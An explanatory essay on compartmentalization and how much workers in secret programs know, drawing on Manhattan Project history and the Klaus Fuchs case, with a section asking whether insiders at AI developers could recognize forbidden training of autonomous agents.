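# Compartmentalization and how little individual workers know about a secret program

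## What compartmentalization is and what a worker can still know

Compartmentalization means dividing a program so that each person receives only the information their task requires. Governments use it in weapons research and intelligence, and companies use a looser version to protect trade secrets. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, and its managers told workers only what they needed to know for their jobs, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014).

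Organizations usually compartmentalize work to limit damage, since a spy can give away only what he knows. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Need-to-Know*, a guidance sheet for holders of security clearances, presents the principle as a limit on the harm that a trusted insider can do. But the same restrictions can keep honest employees from learning enough to object to the work or describe it to an inspector. How much these employees know therefore matters for enforcing any rule that an organization could break in secret. In AI governance, for example, some proposals would restrict developers to tools and narrow systems and forbid them from training autonomous agents. Enforcement would depend partly on insiders noticing a breach, but the people who label data, write training exercises or run the computers might not be able to tell.

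### Clearance, access and need-to-know

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary of security terms defines compartmentalization as a "nonhierarchical grouping of information" that controls access more finely than classification levels can alone. The Department of Defense's *DoD Security Lexicon* (2013) lists three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, for information whose leak officials could reasonably expect to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage, respectively. Compartments cut across these levels. Each has its own list of permitted people and its own indoctrination, a formal briefing on entry, so two engineers with Top Secret clearances may have no right to enter each other's laboratory.

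Under the need-to-know rule, a clearance alone does not give a person access to information; their task must also require it. NIST's *need-to-know* entry gives the official definition as a determination that someone "requires access to specific classified information" to carry out a lawful and authorized government function. In a second wording in the same entry, an authorized holder of the information makes this decision. In practice, the person who has a document often decides whether a colleague should get it.

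Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets three conditions for access to classified information. An agency must have found the person eligible, the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person must have a need-to-know. A clearance meets only the first condition, so cleared staff still can't see information their jobs don't require. Some information from foreign governments can go to people who need it but have no clearance, as long as it gets the protection the foreign government required. Agencies can also waive the need-to-know condition for historians, former presidents and some former senior officials.

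The government can create a special access program for its most sensitive work, with stricter access rules than the classification level normally requires. Unless the president authorizes someone else, only a few senior officials, including the secretaries of state and defense, may create one. The number of people with access should ordinarily be "reasonably small". An agency head may also limit access within the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, to the director and one other employee, or in extreme cases to the director alone.

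The *Glossary Handbook*, another American defense glossary, defines access as the ability and opportunity to obtain knowledge of classified information. The Department of Defense lexicon also counts physical proximity to property as access. Under this wider definition, a cleaner or a machinist can have access to an object without being told what it is.

### Task, product and purpose

A worker's knowledge of a secret program has three levels. The task is what the worker does, the product is what the work contributes to, and the purpose is what the product is for.

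A machinist who makes precision tubes may know her task thoroughly, including the alloy, inside diameter and wall thickness, without knowing what the tubes are for. They might be rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. Similar centrifuges can produce uranium for power station fuel or for the core of a bomb, so a machinist who recognized the product as a centrifuge rotor would still not know its purpose.

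Workers do not always learn these things in that order. Someone may be sure that the factory serves the army, which is a rough idea of its purpose, without knowing what it makes. The common claim that a workforce "did not know" therefore needs to specify what the workers did not know, since they may have known the purpose but not the product, or the reverse.

### Four sources of ignorance

Division of labor keeps workers ignorant even when no one is hiding anything. IPWatchdog's *Who Needs to Know?* (2021), an article in the intellectual property trade press, traces the idea to the assembly line, where the worker who mounted the wheel didn't need to understand the rest of the car. Frederick Winslow Taylor, who published *The Principles of Scientific Management* in 1911, was the chief architect of this approach, which assigns each predictable step to a separate worker. Factory owners adopted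 it for efficiency and profit. Costas and Grey, in *Secrecy at Work* (2016), a scholarly study of secrecy in organizations, would not call the resulting ignorance secrecy. They follow the philosopher Sissela Bok in defining secrecy as intentional concealment, and they exclude cases where people leave out information that is irrelevant to their conversation. By that definition, a foreman who never mentions centrifuges to a machinist because the subject never comes up is not keeping a secret.

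Withheld information is different, because somebody has decided that the machinist should not have it. Her drawing has a part number instead of a name, and her badge does not open the door to the assembly hall. Costas and Grey call walling off knowledge in this way "epistemic compartmentalization", and they point out that the walls are sometimes physical, such as those around a laboratory. A worker in this position can usually tell there is something she does not know, because she walks past the locked door every morning.

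Managers may fill the gap with a cover story, a false or partial account of the work given to outsiders, staff or both. If the foreman tells the machinist that the tubes go into cream separators for dairies, she has less reason to wonder and will repeat the story in good faith to anyone who asks. A partial account can hold up better than an invented one, because every detail she can check is correct. Some cover stories need a front organization, an institution that presents itself as civilian or commercial while serving a hidden program. Soviet biological weapons research relied heavily on such organizations.

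Workers also keep themselves ignorant by not asking. Costas and Grey describe how a culture of "not telling" can go together with one of "not asking", so that people don't ask about their neighbors' work even when nothing physical prevents them. The U.S. Marine Corps guidance makes it a duty for people with clearances to limit their own requests for information. Workers may also have private motives for not asking, such as good wages or a suspicion that the answer would be unpleasant.

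An outsider cannot easily distinguish not asking from what Costas and Grey call public secrecy, in which the people involved know something but do not speak of it openly. A worker who tells an interviewer "I never asked" may know nothing or a good deal. The four sources also call for different remedies. An informed interviewer can often repair the effects of division of labor with a few explanations. A cover story is worse for an investigator than a worker's lack of knowledge, because workers who believe it give false testimony confidently and sincerely.

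### What a worker can infer

Workers also learn things that nobody tells them. The machinist handles the alloy and may know that it costs far more than ordinary steel. She sees whether the order is for twenty tubes or twenty thousand. If the company starts issuing radiation badges, she can rule out a dairy as the customer. She can also pick up clues from the inspectors' accents, uniforms or business cards, the delivery addresses on the crates, and conversations at lunch.

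Each of these observations alone fits many explanations. Strong, light tubes are also used in aircraft and rockets, and almost any industry could place a large order. Fewer explanations fit all the observations together. The term for this process in the Department of Defense lexicon is "compilation", with "mosaic effect" as a synonym. It covers items that are individually unclassified, or classified at a lower level, but become more sensitive when combined because they reveal an additional association or relationship. The entry concerns documents, but someone who spends a year in one building combines what she notices in much the same way.

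What a worker can infer from these clues depends on what she already knows. A machinist who has never heard of isotope separation could notice every clue and conclude nothing, while a colleague with a physics degree might need only the alloy and the badges. Any conclusion is normally a suspicion, which a good cover story can dispel.

Workers in integrating roles have to guess much less, because their jobs require combining the results of several compartments. Examples are the engineer who fits the tube to its bearing and motor, and the test manager who has to explain why the assembled machine broke apart from vibration. A program can limit the number of these jobs but cannot eliminate them, because the parts eventually have to work together. Costas and Grey describe organizations as having "epistemic cabling" as well as walls, meaning the official and unofficial channels through which people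 share secret knowledge. An integrator is connected to several of these channels. Even so, a person who understands the whole machine may not know what the customer intends to do with it.

### What a witness needs

An insider witness is a worker whose account could help reveal a hidden program, whether by reporting it, defecting or answering an interviewer's questions. A useful witness must see something, recognize what it means and be able to describe it. Compartmentalization mainly hinders the first two. Willingness to come forward is a separate problem that involves law, loyalty and fear, and it arises only for someone who has noticed something.

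A worker can provide revealing information without recognizing its significance. If a machinist tells an interviewer the alloy, diameter and wall thickness of a part, anyone who knows what a centrifuge rotor looks like can learn a great deal from her answer. A worker who reports unprompted must already have grasped that something is wrong, and where a rule permits one product and forbids a similar one, that takes some knowledge of the product or its purpose. Interviews can therefore draw on task-level knowledge that would never have led to a report, but someone has to find the worker and ask.

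### Tools, agents and reinforcement learning

For AI, a witness would have to distinguish tools from autonomous agents. A tool, or narrow system, is built for a bounded task under human direction. For example, it marks possible tumors on a scan or translates a contract, and a person decides what happens next. An autonomous agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human direction. An agent assigned to cut a company's travel costs might read the expense records, compare fares, rebook flights, write to the affected staff, and check a week later whether costs had fallen.

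The difference is one of degree, in how long the chain of actions is and how rarely a person steps in. The underlying model can be the same. Developers can turn a sufficiently capable question-answering model into an agent by connecting it to other software and running it in a loop, so that it receives the result of each action before it picks the next.

One important way to train a model for such work is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a training program adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. The model practices in a training environment, which is a simulated workplace, program or website with tasks and a scoring method. For example, the environment might be a copy of an online shop, and the task might be to return a jacket and get a refund. The model opens the order page, clicks, types and reads what appears until it finishes or runs out of steps.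 One complete attempt is called a rollout. A scoring program then checks the shop's records and gives 1 point if the refund is there and 0 otherwise.

A single score carries little information, so the model usually makes several rollouts of the same task. In one common method, the training program compares each rollout's score with the group average. If 4 rollouts out of 16 obtain the refund, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. The program uses these differences to adjust the numbers inside the model, making the choices in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. Over a very large number of tasks, the model gets better at completing them.

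RL can train agents, but it can also train a model to answer a mathematics question in one go or to write replies that people rate highly. A worker who learned only that her output feeds RL would know something about how the product is trained, but not whether it is an agent.

Different kinds of worker see different parts of this process. Data labelers and raters tag, write or rate the examples that developers use to train or test a model. A rater might spend the day choosing the better of two answers. Environment writers build the imitation shop, the refund task and the scoring rule. Infrastructure engineers run the computers used for rollouts and training, and can do much of that job without reading any of the tasks.

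Commercial work of this kind normally relies on contracts and nondisclosure agreements, without security clearances. Costas and Grey call this formal secrecy, which is officially sanctioned and protects trade secrets such as Google's search algorithm. They also argue that secrecy is endemic in ordinary organizations, that much of it is legitimate, and that some organizations hide more than they practically need to. A labeler can therefore conclude very little from a company's refusal to name the product, because she could be asked to sign the same form whether the company is hiding a permitted system from competitors or a forbidden one from inspectors.

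## Workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford who were not told about the bomb

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, oversaw three main sites that were far apart. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, factories separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from the far more common uranium-238. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, turned uranium into plutonium, the other bomb material. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. Even a worker who saw everything at Oak Ridge or Hanford would have seen only how one of the bomb materials was made.

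### How Groves divided the work

Groves wanted each man to know what he needed for his job "and nothing else". The Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, wrote this need-to-know rule into its regulations, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a history by the US government's National Counterintelligence Center. The District also told supervisors to organize employees into small teams, each of which worked on its own phase and could not inspect or discuss the others' work.

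Civilian research agencies had compartmentalized their uranium work since 1940, and the Army extended the practice to almost everything else. It broke up the blueprints of the production plants so that no one person could learn much about the whole. It had commercial firms make equipment in one place and assemble it in another. Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that none could easily work out what the materials were for.

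Sites needed written agreements to exchange information. In June 1943 Groves settled such an agreement between Los Alamos and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked on reactors. It named the people who could share information and barred them from discussing production reactors, weapons or schedules. To discuss the most sensitive matters, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. Within Los Alamos, Oppenheimer let his senior scientists talk much more freely.

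A worker's badge showed how much he or she could know. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges, while senior physicists and engineers wore white ones and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. Badges also controlled movement inside a plant. At Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge factories, a worker had a separate badge for each building she could enter. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

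Code words replaced sensitive names in documents and conversation. Los Alamos was Site Y, plutonium was 94, and the physicist Arthur Compton was A. H. Comas. William Wilcox, a young chemist at Y-12, worked with uranium but was threatened with imprisonment if he called it anything but "Tuballoy", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*. Unlike most of the people around him, he knew what the material was.

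All workers signed a pledge of silence, and the District reminded them of it with billboards, training films, payroll inserts and stickers on telephones. At Hanford, Newton Stapleton, who came from the legal department of the chemical company DuPont, was the company's head of security. He recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Newton Stapleton's Interview* that DuPont's leaders urged workers to keep quiet about their jobs. Security officers could not tell most workers what the secret was, so they had to appeal to their trust, patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front.

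Groves applied the same rule to more senior people, including members of Congress. Until early 1944 the project drew on general Army funds, and nobody had to explain the spending. When it needed at least $600 million for one year, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives in February and four senators in June. Most of the other members voted for the money without knowing what it was for.

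### How many workers, and how long they stayed

Popular accounts usually put the workforce at 125,000 to 130,000, which is roughly its peak size. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) gives a peak of 125,310 active employees, in June 1944, based on monthly figures from a once-secret personnel report. Total hires were far higher, at about 610,000 by the end of 1946, and over 560,000 people had left by then. For the period up to August 1945, which matters more for the wartime secret, Wellerstein estimates about 485,000 hires. This assumes that the project replaced about 17 percent of its workers every month, the rate that best reproduced the recorded total. Some people may have been hired more than once, so the number of individuals could be lower.

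Turnover was highest in construction. An average of 20 percent of construction workers left each month at Hanford and 17 percent at Oak Ridge, compared with 6.6 percent of the people who operated the Oak Ridge plants. If everyone in a group had been equally likely to leave, half of the new construction workers at Hanford would have gone within about three months, and half of the new operators at Oak Ridge within about ten. These estimates are rough because newcomers tend to quit sooner than longer-serving workers, but the difference between builders and operators is large enough to remain even allowing for that.

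Many people therefore saw the project only briefly and at an early stage. A carpenter who spent the autumn of 1943 at Hanford might have built forms for concrete walls and left before anyone installed equipment behind them. He needed no cover story because the building was not yet in use. But each departing worker took home some knowledge of the project, which was a problem for Groves. In March 1944 the military commander of Los Alamos, Colonel Whitney Ashbridge, blamed rumors in the area partly on the thousands of local construction workers who had worked on the site.

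### A shift at the Y-12 plant

Y-12 separated uranium with calutrons, machines that gave uranium atoms an electric charge and sent them through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 followed a slightly tighter curve than the uranium-238, so it could be collected separately. The plant had 22,000 workers at its peak, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Rockwell on Calutrons*. Many of the operators were young women just out of high school.

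Patricia Hansard was one of the workers who were not told about the bomb. She applied in Knoxville in 1943, at about eighteen, waited three or four weeks for her clearance, and spent about a week on aptitude tests and training before she moved to the plant. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Patricia Hansard's Interview*, recorded in 1965, she said that for the day shift she left home before six, joined a line of cars to Oak Ridge, clocked in at about ten to seven, and changed into a blue uniform that had to stay in the building.

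She then took her place at a cubicle, a control panel that reminded her of a large telephone switchboard with knobs. Every thirty minutes she read certain meters and wrote down the values, and every hour she read others. The readings, which she remembered as temperatures, had to stay at a set point. When one drifted, she turned one knob after another, sometimes for hours, to bring it back. If she failed, a supervisor came to help. If he failed too, the crew shut the unit down, pulled it out and cleaned it, which took two or three days.

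Ruth Huddleston, who did the same job in 1944 and 1945, remembered a room with twenty or thirty women on stools. The women rarely left their stools except to get a drink or use the bathroom, because a needle could swing out of range at any moment. Both women worked eight-hour shifts that rotated between day, evening and night.

Hansard saw more of the plant than most operators did. She also worked a floor below in the vacuum section, where she loaded dry ice into pits every hour and watched red and green lights that showed which units were running. She saw a crane lift out the finished units and knew they went to a chemical laboratory for washing. She had badges for several buildings and believed she had watched the operation from beginning to end. By her account, she still had no idea what the plant made. She had studied chemistry in high school, but nothing she saw resembled what she had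 learned there.

She did have a rough idea of the purpose. The job advertisements described the work as essential to the war and very secret, and she chose Oak Ridge over local factories partly for that reason and partly for the pay. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Ruth Huddleston's Interview*, recorded in 2018, Huddleston recalled that her trainers explained the gauges, warned the women not to repeat outside the plant anything they learned there, and said they would be fined and dismissed if they talked. She too understood that she was helping to win the war, "but we didn't know what on earth we would be helping do."

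According to the National Counterintelligence Center, officials invented a plausible but misleading description of the process and product for workers at the electromagnetic plant, and warned them that they were hearing it only because it would help them do their jobs. The warning cleverly made the false story seem like a secret. Neither Hansard nor Huddleston mentioned such a story, so either it reached only some of the staff or it made little impression on them.

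Both women also said they habitually did not ask about their work. Hansard said that no one would have told her anyway, and that it did not matter because she was helping the war effort. Seven decades later, Huddleston found her silence harder to explain. She had wondered whether the cubicle might blow up, but could not remember ever asking another operator what they were doing.

Some details in these memories are wrong or uncertain. Hansard recalled hearing on the radio that President Roosevelt had announced an atomic bomb dropped on Iwo Jima, but the president was Truman and the target was Hiroshima. Her description of tasks she repeated for two years is probably more reliable than her memory of one broadcast. A popular story about a man in a suit who lectured the trainees on their last day comes from Gladys Owens, a former operator who told it during a visit to Y-12 in 2004, according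 to Blue Ridge Country's *Girl Power, Circa 1940*. Owens had earlier identified herself at a local museum as the woman in a famous wartime photograph of the control room, according to *The Calutron Girls*, a local history page. Her story is consistent with what Huddleston remembered of her training, but Owens told it almost sixty years later, so the exact words she attributed to the man are not reliable.

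### Guesses, rumors and leaks

Some workers worked out more than Hansard did. A young secretary at Oak Ridge wrote to her uncle that the war would end soon, once "the product" was finished. She left the letter on a bus, someone found it, and she lost her job, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF*. She evidently expected a decisive weapon, or something close to it, and either did not know its name or was careful not to write it down.

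Her case was one of many. From September 1943 the District investigated more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaked information and took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations of the rules for classified material, according to its own history, as summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been inadvertent, and some had nothing to do with the project. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached that God's power was greater than the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Uranium's potential had been public knowledge before the war, so people could say alarming things about it without having learned any secret.

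Rumors also grew around the sites because of how the project affected people living nearby. At Hanford the Army moved about 1,200 residents off their land, and in the spring of 1943 DuPont began looking for housing for thousands of newcomers. Resentful local people spread rumors, newspapers criticized the company, and local officials made unfounded statements. The Army's area engineer, Lieutenant Colonel Franklin Matthias, went to service club meetings to calm people. A secret project the size of a town attracted attention even from people who knew nothing about plutonium.

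In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked all editors and broadcasters, under a voluntary code, not to mention atomic energy, uranium and a list of related subjects. Groves had at first feared that this would do more harm than good, a reasonable concern because the list gave every newsroom in the country clues about the project. Serious lapses still occurred. Late that year a *Washington Post* columnist reported that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and a Spokane newspaper reprinted the item. At almost the same time, several Tennessee papers quoted the head of the state's draft system as saying that Oak Ridge was secretly producing "a weapon that possibly might be the one to end the war". The censors had both stories withdrawn before they spread widely, but an Oak Ridge worker who read one of the Tennessee papers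 could have learned more about the project from it than from her supervisor.

*The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints a newspaper article about Los Alamos that Wellerstein considers the worst leak. John Raper published it in the *Cleveland Press* in March 1944 after a vacation in New Mexico. He named Oppenheimer, described a guarded city of several thousand people, and passed on local theories that it was developing poison gas, explosives or a beam that could stop the engines of German planes. He also repeated gossip that every mechanic there had to hand his work to another before finishing it. Wellerstein considers this an exaggeration, though not a wild one. The physicist Henry Smyth once joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself, because he ran two divisions of the project.

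Raper's article shows how much people outside the project could learn. They knew about the site, its director, the compartmentalization and the explosions, but still wrongly concluded that the secret was a ray. Groves blocked any follow-up and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

After the war, officials celebrated the project's secrecy. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* recalls that the director of the Office of Censorship called it the "best-kept single secret of the war". On his nuclear history blog, Restricted Data, Wellerstein treats that phrase as Army publicity. He argues that shortly before Hiroshima, Washington politicians and journalists regarded the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon as an open secret. He attributes much of the secrecy to luck, since many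 clues were available to an enemy and the Axis powers seem not to have pieced them together. The Soviet Union did, with the help of spies inside the project.

### Did most workers really not know?

Historians often state that most workers did not know what they were making. In Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alexandra Levy says she believes that most of the project's more than 600,000 workers did not know the goal was a new type of bomb. The National Counterintelligence Center states that most workers did not know exactly what their own facility made. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* makes the more cautious claim that "many" found out from radio reports of Hiroshima.

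None of these sources gives a proportion or cites a wartime survey. Hansard comes closest to giving a number, doubting that even ten or twelve people at Oak Ridge knew. She was guessing, since she had not known herself and would have had no way to recognize a colleague who did. Her figure is probably too low for a site with tens of thousands of employees, because senior engineers and scientists with white badges generally knew the goal.

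Most workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford probably did not know about the bomb, partly because so many were construction workers, who left quickly and often never saw a plant in operation. This is much weaker evidence about groups such as chemists, maintenance engineers and shift supervisors, who stayed longer and handled the material or the machines. Their knowledge would be the most useful to measure, but nobody seems to have counted how many of them knew.

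Postwar testimony also tends to overstate how little workers knew. A worker who had guessed correctly in 1944 had good reason to keep quiet, since officials had threatened her with fines and dismissal. Later she may have found it simpler, and a better story, to say that news of the bomb had astonished her. Huddleston did not even tell her family about her job, and a granddaughter with a school assignment on Oak Ridge was surprised to learn that she had worked there.

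There is good evidence that workers did not know they were helping to make enriched uranium or an atomic bomb, but not that they were unaware of the work's purpose. Hansard and Huddleston both knew they were doing secret war work and hoped it would shorten the war. Neither was deceived about which side she was helping or about the possibility that the product was dangerous. Huddleston later disliked having had a part in so many deaths.

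### The dispute over delay

The scientists objected to compartmentalization because they needed one another's results. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had helped start the American program by getting Albert Einstein to write to Roosevelt in 1939, made the strongest complaint. He told a congressional committee after the war that compartmentalization had kept scientists from realizing that enough uranium-235 for bombs could be produced, because the two halves of the answer were in different compartments. Without that barrier, he claimed, "We could have had it eighteen months earlier."

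Other scientists thought compartmentalization did great harm but did not estimate how much. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, left Los Alamos after a month because he found the policy depressing and thought he would be more useful at his old company. In December 1942 Compton suggested freeing more responsible people from the restrictions. British scientists who arrived that year thought the project was already too divided to work efficiently, and soon suspected the Americans of using the policy as an excuse to withhold information from them. James Franck, a German-born physicist at Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be strict about secrecy, but thought this had wasted the country's talent and time.

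Groves thought that his rule saved time because it made people, in his words, "stick to their knitting" and reminded them that the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy their curiosity. This argument is convincing for an operator at a cubicle, who could keep a needle in place without understanding isotopes. It is weaker for research, because a scientist often cannot tell in advance whose result will solve a problem, and so cannot show a need to know that result.

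Szilard's figure of eighteen months is hard to accept as a measurement of the delay. Eighteen months before August 1945 was February 1944, when construction was still near its peak. To have bombs by then, the government would have had to start building the plants much earlier. The insight Szilard described was therefore probably missed before Groves took charge, since the government was already awarding contracts for the expansion in the spring of 1942. If so, Szilard had a stronger case against compartmentalization than against Groves. He also argued that the policy had not been very successful because important information gradually leaked through anyway. That may be true, but it would also mean that compartmentalization caused less delay.

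In *Groves and the Scientists*, the historian Stanley Goldberg (1995) noted that later histories had made much of the scientists' virtuoso performance. In Goldberg's assessment, Groves understood that their contribution was crucial but was only one of many critical components. If Goldberg is right, time lost in a laboratory delayed the bomb only when the rest of the project was waiting for the result. The builders at Oak Ridge and Hanford often did not wait. They froze designs before the research was finished and skipped the usual pilot plants, which led to shutdowns and constant troubleshooting. Some of the project's delays came from this haste and are difficult to separate from those caused by secrecy.

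### Feynman's safety visit

The clearest case against keeping plant workers ignorant concerns safety. In his 1975 lecture "Los Alamos from Below", Richard Feynman, who had been a young theoretical physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that the senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how a bomb worked, and that those below them did not know what they were handling. Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, visited the plant and saw workers moving a large container of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was purified, and they saw no reason not to.

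The Army had reasoned that there was no danger because the plant would never have enough purified uranium in one place for a bomb. This was correct for dry metal but badly wrong for uranium dissolved in water. Water slows down neutrons, the particles that carry a chain reaction from one atom to the next, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. A small fraction of the amount needed for a bomb can therefore start a chain reaction in water. Such an event, called a criticality accident, would not destroy a city, but the burst of radiation could kill people standing nearby.

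General caution would not have protected the workers. Purified uranium-235 looks like ordinary uranium, and the danger depends on how much of it there is, how close together the containers stand and how much water is present. Someone who thinks of it as a chemical product will reasonably store it in neat rows in a single room, which can put too much of it too close together.

Los Alamos scientists calculated safe quantities, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to deliver the figures. Feynman expected the officers to object to his explaining the physics, so Oppenheimer had told him to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood how the danger arose. By Feynman's account, the senior officer thought about it for five minutes and agreed.

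Feynman was a gifted storyteller who liked to make security rules look foolish, and Restricted Data treats his tales as a distinct genre about absurd secrecy. He may have embellished the dialogue over thirty years, but the physical danger he described would have been the same for workers who were forbidden to know about it. After the engineers heard his explanation, they began to redesign the plant, and when Feynman returned some months later, they asked him to check the drawings.

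## How Klaus Fuchs got through the compartments

Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist who spied on the British and American bomb programs for the Soviet Union. He confessed to spying from the end of 1941 until February 1949. His employers kept giving him jobs that required secret information, so he did not have to break into an office or trick a colleague to get it. By 1945 that information included the design of the plutonium bomb.

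Much of the evidence comes from a long case summary that the FBI compiled in 1950. It includes interviews with Fuchs's former colleagues and two statements by Michael Perrin, a British atomic energy official who asked Fuchs in January and March 1950 what he had given away. Perrin believed after the first conversation that Fuchs was holding nothing back, but after the second he was surprised at how much detail Fuchs said he could not remember. The evidence for what Fuchs did not know at each stage is therefore largely his own word, though documents and colleagues support parts of his account.

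### Peierls's group in Birmingham

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party as a student and fled to England in 1933, after the Nazis took power. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Klaus Fuchs*, Britain interned him as a German in 1940, sent him to Canada, and held him there until the physicist Max Born, his employer in Edinburgh, secured his release. In May 1941 Rudolf Peierls invited him to join Tube Alloys, the British bomb project. Peierls, also German-born, had helped show a year earlier that a uranium bomb was possible.

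At the University of Birmingham, Fuchs worked on the mathematics of gaseous diffusion, a way of separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. Pumps push a uranium gas through a porous barrier, and the molecules containing uranium-235 get through slightly more often because they are lighter. One pass multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.0043 at most, so a plant needs thousands of successive stages. Fuchs also developed methods for calculating how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and how efficiently it would explode, so he must have known that the diffusion work was meant to supply material for a bomb.

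Late in 1941 Fuchs told Jürgen Kuczynski, a German Communist economist living in England, that he wanted to help the Soviet Union. This led him to Simon Kremer, secretary to the Soviet military attaché in London. They usually met on weekend evenings, on quiet streets or at busy bus stops. Later Fuchs reported to Kuczynski's sister, Ursula Beurton, an experienced Soviet agent who met him on a country road outside Banbury. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says he began spying after August 1942, when he became a British citizen and then signed the Official Secrets Act, but in his confession Fuchs said he began several months earlier.

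Fuchs gave his contacts spare carbon copies of reports he had typed himself. He told Perrin that in this period he was careful to hand over only the results of his own work. He added a few general remarks, such as that the British were putting up a small test unit in North Wales and that the Americans were doing similar research. He could not have given much more, because he knew almost nothing about nuclear reactors beyond what scientists had published and did not realize that plutonium could replace uranium-235 in a bomb. His contact once asked what he knew about separating uranium electromagnetically, the method that Y-12 later used. The question astonished Fuchs, who had never considered the idea, and he later took it as a sign that the Soviets had another source.

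### A clearance that nobody checked

On November 20, 1943, the head of US Army intelligence asked the State Department for visas for seven people in London, including "K. Fuchs", so that they could leave two days later. Fuchs arrived in the United States on December 3. On December 11, the British Supply Council in North America wrote to General Groves about the group's clearances. The Council explained that anyone entering this work needed a special clearance in England, even if they already had one for ordinary secret war projects, and it listed Fuchs among those who had passed. This letter, dated eight days after he arrived, is the earliest written assurance in the FBI summary.

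Officials then repeated the assurance to one another. In March 1944 the council told Groves that British security had specially cleared every visitor. The Manhattan District passed this on to the FBI that month, in a letter that named Fuchs. In August the council vouched for him again when he moved to Los Alamos. The FBI later found no sign that the District, or the Atomic Energy Commission that succeeded it, had ever investigated him, and no request to check his name against FBI files. The Americans accepted British clearances under a reciprocal agreement.

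The British had received one correct warning. Prime Minister Clement Attlee told Parliament in March 1950 that someone had reported Fuchs as a Communist soon after he reached England, but that the source was the Gestapo, which at the time accused everybody of being a Communist. Distrusting the Nazi police on that subject was reasonable, but dropping the question was harder to justify for a man about to work on the atomic bomb, especially since his own colleagues seem to have learned the answer eventually. Martin Deutsch, a physicist who had known Fuchs at Los Alamos, told the FBI that at a cocktail party at Peierls's home in England at Christmas 1948, someone remarked that Fuchs had belonged to the German Communist Party and that British security was looking into it. Deutsch gave this account after Fuchs's arrest and may have confused the date or the details.

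An American investigation in 1943 might have found no more than the British did, because most of the relevant records were in Britain and Germany. The Americans had less excuse by 1947, because in March 1946 the FBI had received copies of an address book that listed Fuchs among several hundred people. It belonged to Israel Halperin, whom the Canadian authorities accused of spying in a case that later collapsed. The FBI did not investigate the people listed who lived abroad, and the British had the same list. When Fuchs came to Washington in November 1947 for a conference on atomic secrets, the Commission apparently relied on his wartime clearance, and again nobody asked the FBI to check his name.

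Need-to-know rules could not make up for this mistake, because Fuchs's work required secret information. Only a better investigation of his loyalty could have kept him out altogether.

### New York and what Fuchs did not know there

From December 1943 to August 1944, Fuchs belonged to a British team in New York that advised Kellex, the engineering firm designing K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. The team calculated how long the chain of stages would take to settle, how often the control valves should operate, and how much separation the plant would lose when the gas flow fluctuated. The stages fed one another, so the team could not do these calculations from the plans of a single stage.

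Groves or his representative told Kellex officials that they could discuss with the British whatever both countries already knew about the work, but not long-range atomic plans. A. L. Baker, a Kellex vice president, told the FBI that after a meeting on January 5, 1944, which Fuchs attended, the British knew every part of the American plan for the plant. Christopher Kearton, another member of the British team, thought that only he, Peierls and Fuchs had unrestricted access to documents such as the team's reports.

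Fuchs passed those reports to Harry Gold, an American chemist and courier for Soviet intelligence, whom Fuchs knew only as "Raymond". He usually gave Gold the manuscript after a typist had finished with it. He put technical matters in writing because he thought Gold would not understand a spoken explanation. By this time he had abandoned his rule of giving only his own results, and he also described the scale and approximate timing of the American program.

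His knowledge had large gaps. He knew that the Americans were building a diffusion plant and an electromagnetic plant at a place called Site X, but told Perrin that he did not know where it was. He later told the FBI that he had placed it somewhere in the southeastern United States, which was correct. He knew hardly anything about the electromagnetic process. Above all, he still did not understand the importance of plutonium, although the reactor at Hanford that would produce it was nearly finished. Perrin recorded that at Los Alamos Fuchs realized "for the first time the full nature and magnitude" of the American program.

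The compartments did restrict Fuchs before his transfer. After more than two years of spying, most of them spent close to the center of the diffusion project, he had still missed one of the two routes to a bomb. A committee of senior scientists that reviewed the damage for the Atomic Energy Commission in 1950 concluded that his information about the diffusion plant was largely theoretical and revealed nothing significant about how the Americans made the barriers.

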